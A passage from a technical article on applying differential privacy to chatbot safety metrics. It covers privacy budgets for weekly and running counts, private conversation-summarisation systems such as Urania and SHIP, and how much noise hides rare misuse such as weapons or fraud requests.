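Such a count doesn't measure volume. The user with 100 fraud conversations counts the same as someone who asked once out of curiosity, and if the same 211 people make twice as many attempts next week, the count stays the same. The count also saturates when events are frequent. At a refusal rate of 3 percent per conversation, a user with 100 conversations has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one refusal, so doubling the rate would barely change the count among heavy users.

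The company can recover some information about volume by sorting users into bands, for example one fraud conversation, two to nine, and ten or more. Each user belongs to only one band, so by parallel composition every band can use the metric's full share of 0.2. Bands help only when there are many heavy users. In the fraud example, the top band holds 11 users, and an error of ±15 would hide them.

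### A year of weekly reports

If each weekly report protects individual conversations with ε = 1, a year of reports does too, because each conversation falls in only one week and parallel composition applies. But a user who has one conversation every week appears in all 52 reports, so the bound on that user's total privacy loss rises to ε = 52.

To hold a user's total privacy budget for the year at 1, the company can give each week 1/52, which leaves 1/260 for each metric that week. The Laplace scale is then 260 and the error about ±780. There can't be more users with a flag than flagged conversations, so in the example service the error would be at least 2.6 percent of the refusals count, 39 percent of the self-harm count and nearly twice the fraud count.

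Gaussian noise gives much smaller errors over this many releases. With 260 counts, a yearly ε of 1 and a δ of one in a billion, the standard conversion gives an error of about ±210. That is accurate enough to spot large changes in the self-harm count, but not to measure fraud or weapons requests.

### Running totals

Staff may also want a running total, such as the number of fraud conversations since January. Adding fresh noise to each new total is wasteful, because a conversation from the first week counts toward all 52 totals. The binary tree mechanism, which several groups of researchers proposed around 2010, avoids this:

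1. Publish a noisy count for each week.
2. Whenever a block of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 weeks is complete, publish a noisy count for that block.
3. Compute each running total from the fewest blocks that cover it. The total after 13 weeks is the sum of an 8-week block, a 4-week block and one week.

Over a year, each week falls into at most six blocks, so each block gets ε/6, and no total needs more than five blocks.

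*A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* (2023) describes the tree as a factorisation mechanism, another name for the matrix mechanism. The running totals are the workload, and the tree's blocks are the strategy. A later strategy is the square root of the workload matrix, meaning the matrix that gives the workload when multiplied by itself. Each week's count then enters successive partial sums with shrinking weights of 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on.

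For one metric at a total ε of 1, with nobody counted more than once, the errors in the year's last total are roughly these:

| Method | 52 weekly totals | 8,760 hourly totals |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh Laplace noise on every total | ±156 | ±26,000 |
| Adding up the noisy counts for each period, Laplace | ±20 | ±260 |
| Binary tree, Laplace | ±30 | ±90 |
| Square-root factorisation, Gaussian (δ of one in a billion) | ±30 | ±50 |

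For weekly reports, adding up the published figures is the most accurate method. The tree and its successors are worth using for a dashboard that updates every hour.

*The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that, when δ is zero, the largest error over n totals must grow at least as fast as log²(n)/ε. The tree matches this rate, so other factorisations can only improve the constant factor. The proof also covers methods that receive the whole year's data at once, so the difficulty comes from publishing all the totals, not from publishing them live.

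The standard problem assumes that each person contributes at most one event. This assumption works for protecting single conversations but fails for regular users. Someone with a flagged conversation every week appears in all 101 blocks completed in a year, so the noise scale would have to rise from 6 to 101 to protect them.

Epasto, Lyu and Manurangsi (2026), in *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory*, study the harder case, in which a user can enter and leave a count many times. For a chatbot, this could be the number of users the company currently considers at risk. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a 10 percent relative error that they allow throughout, the best achievable error grows with the cube root of T, the number of updates. If every user has at most w updates, the error grows only with the square root of w. If k users exceed w, the company can ignore their updates after the w-th,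 which adds at most k to the error. With a million updates, at most 100 users can have more than 10,000 each. Setting w to 10,000 therefore gives an error of about 100 from the noise and at most 100 from the ignored updates.

Their new result is that any private method with comparable accuracy needs nearly T^(1/3) bits of memory, where T is the number of updates, mainly to record who has exceeded the cap. For a billion updates, that is on the order of a thousand bits. This is trivial for a company that stores the whole log, but having to keep a list of the people who exceeded the cap is more awkward.

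### Protecting a window of time

A company can also make a weaker privacy promise, protecting everything one user did in a given period, such as a day. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) describes this unit, which falls between the conversation and the user. If the example service protects each user's week, the weekly reports cover separate units, so each report can use the full ε of 1, with an error of ±15 on counts of users, for as long as the service runs.

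A weekly guarantee of ε = 1 hides whether someone discussed self-harm in a particular week, and how often within it. It doesn't hide a habit, because the privacy loss bound for a person who raises the subject every week is still 52 over the year. A crisis that runs from Sunday night into Monday falls in two weeks, so its bound is 2. To protect any four consecutive weeks at ε = 1, the company would set each week's ε to 0.25, and the error would rise to ±60.

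Luo and colleagues used 43.4 million Amazon reviews from 3.7 million users to simulate how the choice of privacy unit affects the number of jobs a system can grant. Over 50 days, about 15,000 jobs requested privacy budget. Three quarters were simple statistics and the rest were machine-learning models, and each requested the least data and budget that would meet its accuracy goal. The system could grant 13,800 jobs when it protected single reviews, 10,400 when it protected a user's day, and 6,700 when it protected the whole user. The statistics required capping each user's contribution at 20 reviews a day and 100 in total. The ratios depend on this mix of jobs, so a chatbot company with a few weekly counts would see different ones.

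### Budgets attached to blocks of data

Lécuyer and colleagues at Columbia University divide the incoming data into blocks, for example one per day, and give each block its own budget. A query uses budget only from the blocks it reads. They prove that the privacy loss for the whole stream is at most the largest loss of any block. Once a block has used up its budget, the system no longer uses it for queries, but new blocks arrive with their full budgets.

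In the example service, each week's log would be a block with ε = 1. The five regular counts could use 0.8 of that, for an error of ±19 each, and leave 0.2 for later questions. If staff then want to know how many conversations in the past quarter mentioned a new scam, they can take 0.2 from each of the 13 blocks and add noise once to the combined count, for an error of ±15. Adding up 13 separate weekly counts at 0.2 would give an error of ±50. Lécuyer and colleagues saw a larger gap when they tested the accuracy of a model of taxi rides. Without combining blocks, the test needed about 10 times as much data with blocks of 500,000 rides, and almost 100 times as much with blocks of 100,000.

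Blocks by date protect single conversations, so a user with conversations in 52 blocks still has a bound of 52. For user-level protection, the company can make each user's whole history a block. New budget then comes only from new users, and Lécuyer and colleagues think this is unlikely to be enough for a mature company. Luo and colleagues add that even the number of users is private, so their system estimates it with a noisy counter that uses some of every block's budget. A user whose budget is gone can't contribute to new metrics, even if they keep chatting, so over time the figures would describe mostly newcomers.

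### Filters and individual accounts

The weekly shares of 1/52 assume that staff know in January how much each week will need, but they might use an ε of 0.005 in a quiet week and 0.2 after an incident. Ordinary composition theorems require the ε values to be fixed in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced privacy filters, which let staff choose the values along the way. The simplest filter adds up the ε values and stops the analysis before the total exceeds the budget. An odometer reports the running total and leaves staff to decide when to stop.

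In *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, Feldman and Zrnic (2020) proved that the plain sum also works for Rényi and zero-concentrated accounting, so choosing budgets along the way adds no extra privacy loss there. They also track each user's budget separately. A count of flagged users reveals nothing about someone without a flag, so it uses up budget only for the users it includes. When a user's budget runs out, the system leaves that user out of later counts.

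Suppose each user may appear in at most 10 published counts over the year, across all five metrics and 52 weeks. With Gaussian noise, a yearly ε of 1 and a δ of one in a billion, every count has an error of about ±40, however many questions staff ask. If the company fixes its metrics in advance, Laplace noise with a scale of 10 gives ±30 and needs no δ. With five counts a week for a year, the options compare as follows:

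| What ε = 1 protects | Bound for a user who is in every count | Error on each weekly count of users |
|---|---|---|
| One user's week | 52 | ±15 |
| Any four consecutive weeks of one user | 13 | ±60 |
| One user's year, Laplace noise | 1 | ±780 |
| One user's year, Gaussian noise (δ of one in a billion) | 1 | ±210 |
| One user's year, at most 10 appearances, Laplace noise | 1 | ±30, plus the users left out |

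The method in the last row gives accurate answers only if nearly all users stay under the limit, as Feldman and Zrnic note. Someone who gets a refusal every week drops out of the counts after ten weeks, so the refusals figure would fall in March even though nothing had changed. The method suits rare flags better, but even there an error of ±30 is too large for a weapons count of 40 or fewer. A limit of two appearances reduces the error to ±6, but the company then stops counting users after their second flag. It must also keep each user's remaining budget secret, because a used-up budget would show that the classifier had flagged that person repeatedly.

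A filter could in principle allow more releases by looking at the published results, since most of them reveal less than their ε permits. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) constructs cases in which such a filter permits arbitrarily more releases than one that uses only the list of noise procedures that ran. But when such a filter stops depends on the results, and therefore on the data, and some natural stopping rules of this kind break the privacy guarantee. The paper also proves that a filter without randomness of its own cannot be even minimally useful if it relies only on the accumulated loss and the release rules and protects every possible sequence of releases. For a monitoring team, adding up the ε values is safer.

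### When the budget runs out

Once a filter has halted, staff can still use every figure the company has already published, but they can't run new queries on the same data. If the company has used up its yearly budget by October, staff can't run even a rough private count for an incident in November. Deleting the log doesn't restore the budget, because the earlier figures remain public.

Luo and colleagues simulated how quickly a few large jobs can use up a block's budget. Three quarters of the jobs needed 1 percent of the budget and the rest needed 10 percent. Serving them in order of arrival granted budget to only 28 jobs. A scheduler that released the budget gradually and put small jobs first granted it to up to 100. Another version releases the budget evenly over the time the company keeps the data, so some is always left while the log exists. For logs kept ten weeks at ε = 1, that would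 be 0.1 a week.

A company may prefer to reset the budget each day or week. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) examined the code of a system that reset it daily. Each piece of data a computer sent to Apple had a privacy loss of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total loss of up to 16 a day across four uses, such as emojis and new words. The possible loss was therefore 16 times the number of days since the user had opted in, or 480 after 30 days.

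Resetting the budget each week does not undo earlier releases. If each weekly budget applies only to that week's new conversations, the company can claim ε = 1, provided it says that the guarantee protects one user's week. If it keeps querying old conversations after each reset, the claim fails even for a single conversation. A conversation that stays in the log for a year and enters a new report every week has a bound of ε = 52. If the company deletes each conversation after four weeks, the bound is 4, because at most four weekly budgets apply to it.

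## How has chatbot use been measured under differential privacy?

The staff of the example service know in advance which five harms they want to count, but a provider may also want to learn what people use its chatbot for without drawing up a list of subjects first. Google researchers have built several systems that do this under differential privacy, and have run one on two million Gemini conversations. These systems divide the privacy budget among the stages of one computation, so a stage that gets too little can distort the results of all later stages.

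### Urania, step by step

Urania, the system that Liu and colleagues describe, turns a log of conversations into a list of short topic descriptions. It follows the outline of Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations with its Claude chatbot, which has no formal privacy guarantee. Urania works in five steps:

1. A language model condenses each conversation to a sentence of at most 20 words. Another model converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.
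2. A differentially private version of k-means, a standard method for grouping points, chooses the centres of the clusters. Each conversation joins the cluster with the nearest centre. This step costs ε_c and a small δ.
3. The system adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold. This costs ε_size.
4. The system takes a random sample of conversations from each remaining cluster. For each one, a language model picks up to five keywords from a prepared list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent. This costs ε_hist.
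5. A language model writes a title and a two-sentence description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

The clustering has to be private because, in ordinary clustering, a single unusual conversation can pull a cluster centre towards itself. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on systems of this kind, points out that the centre could then reveal that conversation. A summary that a model writes directly from the conversations could also reveal one, since a single conversation can shape the text. Urania's final step avoids this because the model receives only noisy keywords, so it can't repeat anything else from the conversations, however badly it follows its instructions.

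The total privacy budget is the sum of the budgets for each stage, ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so by parallel composition the number of clusters doesn't affect this total. Writing the descriptions is post-processing, so it uses none of the budget.

Urania samples at most a set number of conversations per cluster, so once a cluster exceeds that number, a new conversation can enter the sample only by replacing another. Five keywords then replace five others, so up to ten counts change, and the privacy loss from this step can be as much as twice ε_hist. The published proof does not account for this because it assumes that adding a conversation can only increase the keyword counts. Including each conversation independently with a fixed probability would avoid the problem.

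The limit of five keywords sets the noise in step 4, which has a scale of 5/ε_hist. At ε_hist = 1, most counts are off by less than 15, but each cluster has 200 counts, so the highest count for a keyword that no conversation mentions will typically be about 25. In a cluster of 150 conversations, that keyword would outrank a real subject that 15 of them share. At ε_hist = 5, the highest count for an unmentioned keyword is only about 5.

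### Building the keyword list

The list of keywords can also leak information. If it came straight from the log, it might include the name of a rare illness because one user had mentioned it. Liu and colleagues tried four ways to build the list. One takes the keywords from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and uses none of the privacy budget. Two others draw three to five candidate keywords from each private conversation, either with a language model or with TF-IDF, a score that favours words common in one text and rare elsewhere. The fourth starts from the public list and adds candidates from the private log.

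The three methods that use private conversations rely on partition selection, a way to publish the names of categories without exposing a category that exists because of one person. The system counts how many conversations produced each candidate, adds noise, and publishes the candidates whose noisy count exceeds a threshold τ. If each conversation can supply k candidates, the version in Urania sets ε′ = ε/k and δ′ = δ/k, and rounds up

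τ = (1/ε′) × ln[(e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1) × δ′)].

With five candidates per conversation, ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the threshold is 66 and the noise has a scale of 5. The system almost never publishes a keyword that occurs in only one conversation. It publishes a keyword that occurs in 40 conversations, like the weapons requests in the example service, about once in 400 attempts.

In their main tests, Liu and colleagues used ε = 1 for the keyword list and ε = 1 for the cluster sizes. They state no δ for the list, but partition selection needs a positive δ, because the threshold would be infinite at δ = 0.

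### The test on public chats

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. Clio's code is not public, so they compared the results with those of a simplified version they wrote themselves. The total in the table is the sum of the two budgets of 1 and the budgets for clustering and keywords. Topic coverage is the share of topics in the non-private summaries that also appear in the private ones.

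| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Clusters | Topic coverage | Average similarity to the nearest non-private summary | Judge prefers the private summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | about 3,700 | 0.723 | 0.750 | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | about 3,300 | 0.461 | 0.749 | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | not reported | 0.271 | 0.748 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | about 300 | 0.078 | 0.774 | 64% |
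| no noise | no noise | unlimited | not reported | 0.907 | 0.759 | not tested |

Liu and colleagues call the row with a total privacy budget (ε) of 5 "high privacy". With that budget, a published result can still change an attacker's odds by a factor of 148, and with a budget of 17, by a factor of 24 million.

When the clustering budget drops from 10 to 8, the system loses 11 percent of its clusters but 36 percent of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they can't identify which kinds from their test. They trace much of the loss to the clustering stage. With a smaller budget, this stage produces fewer usable centres and puts many centres far from any actual conversation, so some are assigned none. *CALLIOPE* (2026), a later system by several of the same researchers, does not use embeddings.

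This hardly affected the preferences of the judge, which is also a language model. The judge preferred the private summary in 62 to 69 percent of cases at every budget, and in 70 percent with the hybrid keyword list.

### Why the measures disagree

Topic coverage checks whether each topic in the non-private summaries also appears in the private ones, so it falls when a topic disappears. The similarity score compares each private summary with the closest non-private one. A system that published 300 broad summaries and missed 90 percent of the topics could still have a high similarity score, because each broad summary would resemble at least one of the thousands of non-private summaries. The similarity score is highest in the row with the worst coverage.

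The judge reads one conversation and two summaries and chooses the better match. It never sees the whole list, so it can't penalise a missing subject. Its choices are also a weak measure of absolute quality. When a language model scored each kind of summary separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4, with the private ones slightly ahead, so the judge was mostly choosing between two poor descriptions.

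In the examples that Liu and colleagues print, the private summaries look worse than the non-private ones. For a user who asks whether the chatbot speaks Russian, the non-private summary is "Russian Language Support and Communication" and the private one is "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". They explain that a word such as "Russian" may be missing from the keyword list. They also suspect that the judge rates broad categories highly because they seem comprehensive, and that human readers would notice the loss of detail. The hybrid list supports that suspicion, since it had the lowest topic coverage (0.446) of the four lists at the same budget but the highest approval from the judge.

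Coverage matters most for safety monitoring, because staff looking for a new kind of fraud need it to appear somewhere in the list, however well the other summaries are written.

Liu and colleagues also tried to measure the privacy protection directly. They made data sets of 100 invented conversations, included one sensitive medical conversation in half of the data sets, and tested whether the summaries revealed its presence. Over 200 runs, a simple detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private system, where 0.5 is guessing. With that many runs, chance moves such a score by about 0.04, so the test barely separates the two systems from guessing or from each other. The test also used a total ε of 21, at which the formal guarantee allows almost any leak.

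### Two million image conversations

Google later applied Urania to conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*). The researchers drew a random sample from 90 days in early 2026 and kept 2.1 million conversations, with 5.2 million prompts, in five categories: social and viral images, marketing, product pictures, architecture and education. Urania grouped the conversations into about 800 clusters, and no one looked at an image or read a prompt.

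A language model also answered 21 yes/no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting or remove a person. Tucker-Ray and colleagues published the percentage of yes answers for groups of conversations. Nearly 80 percent of the social and viral conversations involved people, and users repeated a whole prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change. Jokes and meme formats were among the least common requests.

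The published results have a total ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of zero, with one conversation as the privacy unit. Publication can therefore change an attacker's odds about any one conversation by at most about 4 percent. For a user with 25 image conversations, ε is at most 1.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues don't state how they divided the total privacy budget. It had to cover the clusters, their keywords, the 21 yes/no questions, several multiple-choice questions, the distributions of word counts, rankings by country, and lists of the artists and sports that users mentioned most. Without the shares, a reader can't work out the error in any published percentage. They report a δ of zero, but Urania's published version uses a δ in its clustering, and any private list of keywords would need one as well, so they must have used a variant that they don't describe.

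The smallest differences in the results are not very reliable. In the ranking of countries by requests to change the lighting, Somalia is first with 28.4 percent, just ahead of Malaysia with 28.3 and India with 28.1. The ranking includes any country with more than 100 such conversations in the sample. For a country just above that limit, sampling error alone could put the percentage off by as much as 5 points, before any privacy noise. Tucker-Ray and colleagues treat their results as a guide to direction and rough order. They could not check the model's classifications by reading conversations, because the method was designed so that nobody would read them.

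### What a random sample saves

The total of 0.04 is so low partly because the company analysed only a sample. In Poisson subsampling, the system includes each conversation independently with a fixed probability q. A conversation left out of the sample cannot affect the results, and an attacker doesn't know which ones were left out.

Suppose the analysis of the sample is ε₀-differentially private, and that without a certain conversation some result has probability P. If the conversation is in the log, it stays out of the sample with probability 1 − q, and the result still has probability P. With probability q it enters the sample, and the result has a probability of at most e^ε₀ × P. The overall probability is therefore at most (1 − q) × P + q × e^ε₀ × P, which gives

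ε = ln(1 + q × (e^ε₀ − 1)).

This is amplification by subsampling. With a 1 percent sample, an analysis at ε₀ = 1 has an ε of 0.017 for the full log. If the analysis has a δ, sampling multiplies it by the sampling rate q. The reduction in ε is proportionally smaller when ε₀ is large. At ε₀ = 10, a 1 percent sample only lowers ε to 5.4.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues don't give their sampling rate, so the same total of 0.04 is compatible with very different analyses:

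| Share of conversations in the sample | ε₀ that gives a total of 0.04 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 1% | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | 6.0 |

The sampling rate was probably very low. Google says users had made more than 50 billion images by May 2026. If a third of them came from the 90 days of the study, at one image per prompt and 2.5 prompts per conversation, there were six or seven billion conversations in that period. The 2.1 million conversations left after filtering would be 0.03 percent of those. The original sample was larger, so the analysis may have used an ε₀ of about 4 or 5.

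If half of an ε₀ of 4 were split equally among the 21 yes/no questions, each count would be off by up to about 32 conversations. The resulting percentages would be off by up to 1.3 points in a cluster of average size, about 2,500 conversations, and by up to 63 points in a cluster of 50, the smallest that the study kept.

### What a random sample costs

Sampling adds its own error, and rare events suffer most. If the example service analyses 1 percent of its million conversations and multiplies the counts by 100, the errors from sampling alone are:

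| Metric | True count | Average number in the sample | 95 percent error from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 30,000 | 300 | ±3,400 (11%) |
| Jailbreak attempts | 5,000 | 50 | ±1,400 (28%) |
| Self-harm conversations | 2,000 | 20 | ±870 (44%) |
| Requests for help with fraud | 400 | 4 | ±390 (98%) |
| Requests about biological weapons | 40 | 0.4 | two samples in three contain none |

A company that only wants counts should not sample its logs to save privacy budget. Suppose it needs one count at a total ε of 0.017. It can count the full log and add Laplace noise with a scale of 59. If it instead analyses a 1 percent sample at ε₀ = 1, the noise has a scale of 1, which grows to 100 when the company multiplies the result by 100 to estimate the full count. The sample has more privacy noise as well as sampling error. This is true at every sampling rate q, because the formula for the total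 ε never gives a value below q × ε₀.

Sampling makes sense when reading the conversations takes a lot of computation. Urania needs several language model calls per conversation, which is too much computation for a provider to run on a full log of billions. A small classifier that flags weapons requests can run on every message, so the provider can count rare harms on the whole log and keep the sample for questions that need a large model.

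### Checking the provider's computation

Urania follows the central model, so outsiders have to trust the company with the log and trust that it ran the program it described. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), also from Google, addresses this with secure hardware. The system runs in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor. The machine's owner can't see inside them, but outsiders can verify which program they are running. A language model reads the conversations there, and differentially private aggregation turns its answers into published totals. Outside verifiers can tell whether the system violates its privacy guarantees, even if the provider refuses to cooperate.

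This method's budget is simple to divide if staff ask about only one attribute, such as the subject of the conversation. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) explains that the language model proposes a category for each conversation and that partition selection determines which categories to publish. Each conversation has one category, so the categories don't have to split the budget. If staff also want the user's intent, the tone and the kind of answer, the attributes have to share the budget, and a category needs a higher count to be published. By Urania's threshold formula, at ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the noisy count must be above 14 with one attribute and above 132 with ten. Separate counts for each attribute also can't show which intents go with which subjects.

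### Starting from the analysts' questions

Chen and colleagues built SHIP to fill both gaps. Analysts write down their questions, and a language model derives the attributes needed to answer them. For ordinary chats, these were the user's intent, the subject, any constraints on the answer, and the assistant's strategy. SHIP then builds a three-level tree of categories for each attribute, for example from mathematics to calculus to differential calculus. It publishes a table of synthetic records whose attributes occur together about as often as in the real log. Analysts can query that table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget.

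SHIP measures its privacy budget in ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy. Half the budget goes to the trees of categories and half to the synthetic table. The trees' half is divided equally among all levels of all trees, so with four attributes and three levels, each level of each tree gets 1/24 of the total. Of that share, 90 percent is used to discover categories in the log. The other 10 percent is used to check extra categories that a language model suggests from general knowledge, to make up for those that the noise hides.

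Dividing the budget this finely reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested SHIP on a 2 percent sample of the 838,000 conversations in WildChat. By their formulas, at a total ε of 1, a category needs a noisy count of about 30 among the 17,000 sampled conversations, which corresponds to about 1,500 in the full collection. The 10 percent of the budget for checking suggested categories gives very little accuracy. The noise in that check has a standard deviation of about 17 and the threshold is only 10, so a suggested category that no conversation fits would pass more than a quarter of the time.

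To compare systems, Chen and colleagues gave a language model each system's published output and asked it 300 questions with known answers, half of them about a single attribute. One was what share of web-development requests ask for a table. They used WildChat and SynChat, a collection of 10,000 invented conversations whose true statistics they knew because they had set them. These are the percentages of correct answers:

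| System | WildChat, ε = 1 | WildChat, ε = 10 | SynChat, ε = 1 | SynChat, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urania, adapted to the questions | 6.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 23.3 |
| Categories that a model chose without seeing the data | 35.0 | 38.7 | 18.7 | 16.3 |
| Categories from the data, each attribute separate | 45.3 | 45.3 | 26.0 | 32.3 |
| SHIP | 63.0 | 58.7 | 71.3 | 67.0 |

SHIP outperforms Urania by a wide margin, but the comparison favours SHIP because Urania is designed to explore a log without prepared questions, and its cluster descriptions rarely contain percentages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also warn that a language model produced the "true" answers for WildChat using a three-level tree like SHIP's, and that they haven't measured how much this helps their system.

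SHIP scored lower at ε = 10 than at ε = 1 on both collections, so privacy noise was not what limited it. The choice of categories and the language model's errors probably mattered more. SHIP also did badly when Chen and colleagues used it to measure how conversations move from subject to subject. Each complete sequence of subjects counted as its own category, so most long sequences were too rare to appear in the published figures, which made conversations look shorter than they were.

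### Fixed concepts instead of clusters

Urania's clusters come from the log, so they may change from week to week. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, notes that this makes them unsuitable for comparing the same subject over time, which is the main task in monitoring. The paper's system, DP-SPIN, fixes a list of concepts beforehand from public or separate data. It can't discover a harm missing from the list, but creating the list uses no privacy budget.

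The system gives each record a total weight of at most 1, spread over up to three concepts. At ε = 1, Laplace noise with a scale of 1 is therefore enough for every total, whether the list has 50 concepts or 5,000. However, the totals no longer count records, since a conversation about both fraud and jailbreaking might add half a point to each.

Razeghi compares two ways to use the budget when the report needs only the ten largest concepts. One adds noise to all the totals and picks the ten largest noisy ones, which is post-processing. The other uses part of ε to choose ten concepts with the exponential mechanism and the rest to add noise to those ten totals. The second method lost more of the important concepts at small ε, even though it adds noise to only ten totals. If half of ε = 1 goes to the choice, each of the ten rounds gets 0.05, and a concept needs a lead of 40 records over another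 to be 2.7 times as likely to be chosen in a round. Noise on the full list has a scale of only 1, so choosing first has no advantage.

DP-SPIN also checks what the language model writes, because a differentially private summary can still be false. A model that receives ten noisy keywords may invent a connection between them. Razeghi's program compares each draft with the published figures, rejects any draft that mentions an unlisted concept or reverses a ranking, and has the model write a new one.

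He tested DP-SPIN on consumer complaints, Amazon reviews and Yelp reviews, so its performance on chat logs remains unknown. For comparison, he wrote his own version of Urania because he found no public code. A language model rated summaries produced at ε = 1 on how faithful they were to the published figures, on a scale from 1 to 5. DP-SPIN averaged between 4.7 and 5.0 on the three data sets, and the Urania version between 3.7 and 4.0. On insight, the Urania version scored 4.0 on each data set, and DP-SPIN scored between 3.3 and 4.0.

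Each average comes from only three summaries. The rating also doesn't measure whether a summary describes the underlying records correctly, because the judge saw only what each system had published. A much simpler method did as well as either system on this test. It counted keywords from a fixed public list, added Laplace noise and gave the ten largest counts to a language model. Its summaries scored 5.0 for faithfulness on all three data sets.

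## How small a misuse problem can a private metric reveal?

If noise hides a harm in the counts, a summary based on those counts will miss it, even if the language model reports them accurately. Whether a harm shows up depends on how many conversations involve it, how many other metrics share the privacy budget, and how often the classifier is wrong.

### The smallest measurable count

When m metrics share the budget equally, each count has a 95 percent error of m × ln(20)/ε. If that error is to be at most a fraction r of the true count N, then N must satisfy

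N ≥ m × ln(20) / (r × ε).

Since ln(20) is about 3, keeping a metric's error to 10 percent at ε = 1 requires about 30 flagged conversations times the number of metrics that share the budget.

| Metrics sharing ε = 1 | Smallest count within 10% | Smallest count within 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 150 | 30 |
| 20 | 600 | 120 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 300 |
| 200 | 6,000 | 1,200 |

With five metrics, the example service can measure everything to within 10 percent except its 40 weapons requests. With 50 metrics, it can't measure fraud that precisely either, because an error of ±150 is 37 percent of the 400 fraud requests.

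The formula does not depend on the size of the log, so a large provider can measure much rarer harms at the same ε. A count of 150 is 0.015 percent of a million conversations and 0.00015 percent of 100 million. A small provider with 10,000 conversations a week could not measure anything rarer than 1.5 percent to this accuracy.

Gaussian noise lowers the minimum count when there are many metrics. For 50 metrics and a δ of one in a billion, the minimum falls from 1,500 to about 900. Protecting each user's whole year of activity at ε = 1 raises it substantially. Each of five weekly user counts would then need about 7,800 users with Laplace noise, or 2,100 with Gaussian noise.

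### Would anyone notice a doubling?

Safety staff often care less about the exact count than about whether it has changed. Suppose weapons requests rise from 40 one week to 80 the next. Even exact counts vary by chance. If people make such requests independently and at a steady rate, the weekly count has a variance equal to its average. At an average of 40 requests a week, the difference between two weeks therefore has a variance of 80. Laplace noise with scale b adds 2b² to that variance for each week. With m metrics at ε = 1, the scale is m, so the standard deviation of the difference is √(80 + 4m²).

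| Metrics sharing ε = 1 | Standard deviation of the weekly difference | A rise of 40, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counts, no privacy | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 20.1 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 100.4 | 0.4 |

An alarm that goes off falsely in one ordinary week out of 20 would catch the doubling nearly 90 percent of the time with five metrics, but only about 9 percent of the time with 50, not much above its 5 percent false alarm rate. Real requests probably come in bursts, for instance when a jailbreak spreads on social media, so ordinary weeks may vary more than this model assumes, which would make the doubling harder to detect.

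A lasting rise will eventually become detectable, because each week's noise is independent and averages out over time. But with 50 metrics, staff would wait more than half a year for the evidence to reach three standard deviations, even with a long record of ordinary weeks for comparison. With five metrics, it would reach that level in the first week.

Staff can avoid the wait by giving rare harms a larger share of the budget. If weapons requests get half of it, the doubling is 4.1 standard deviations however many other metrics there are. But staff can reserve a share only for a harm they already expect. If any metric counts a new kind of misuse at first, it will probably be one with a small equal share.

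### Small countries and small languages

A breakdown by country uses no extra privacy budget because of parallel composition, but it adds as much noise to a small country's counts as to a large one's. Suppose a country accounts for 1 percent of the example service's conversations and its users behave like everyone else. If five metrics share the budget equally, each of the country's counts has an error of ±15.

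| Metric | Expected count in 10,000 conversations | Relative error | Conversations a country needs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 300 | 5% | 5,000 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 50 | 30% | 30,000 |
| Self-harm conversations | 20 | 75% | 75,000 |
| Requests for help with fraud | 4 | 375% | 375,000 |
| Requests about biological weapons | 0.4 | 3,750% | 3,750,000 |

No country could reach the last figure, since the whole log holds only a million conversations. If 200 countries had no weapons requests, about five would still show a count of 15 or more each week. Staff who followed up the highest counts would mostly be investigating noise.

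If the country breakdown uses the whole budget, none is left for a separate worldwide count. Staff can add up the countries, but the errors of 200 countries combine to about ±200, which hides the 40 weapons requests. To publish both, the company has to split the budget.

Speakers of small languages and residents of small countries have the same privacy guarantee as everyone else, but the company learns much less about the harms they face. If self-harm conversations in the small country doubled from 20 to 40, the rise would be 1.7 standard deviations of the usual week-to-week difference. The worldwide total would rise by 1 percent, far less than it varies by chance. A flaw that affects only one language, such as poor crisis advice, could go on for months without showing in any published figure.

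Staff can't safely assume that a small group resembles the average. In *Clio*, their account of Anthropic's summarising tool, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese were about elder care and ageing populations more often than usual. Anthropic could make such comparisons because Clio adds no formal privacy noise. Tucker-Ray and colleagues compared word counts and the shares of nouns and adjectives across five categories of use in 2.1 million image conversations. They used a strict ε of 0.04 and concluded that the noise made precise comparisons impossible.

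The company can publish counts for small groups less often. If it combined three months of data before adding noise, the small country would have about 260 self-harm conversations and an error of 6 percent, but the company would discover a first-week crisis three months late. It can also merge small languages into larger groups, but then it would not know which language has the problem.

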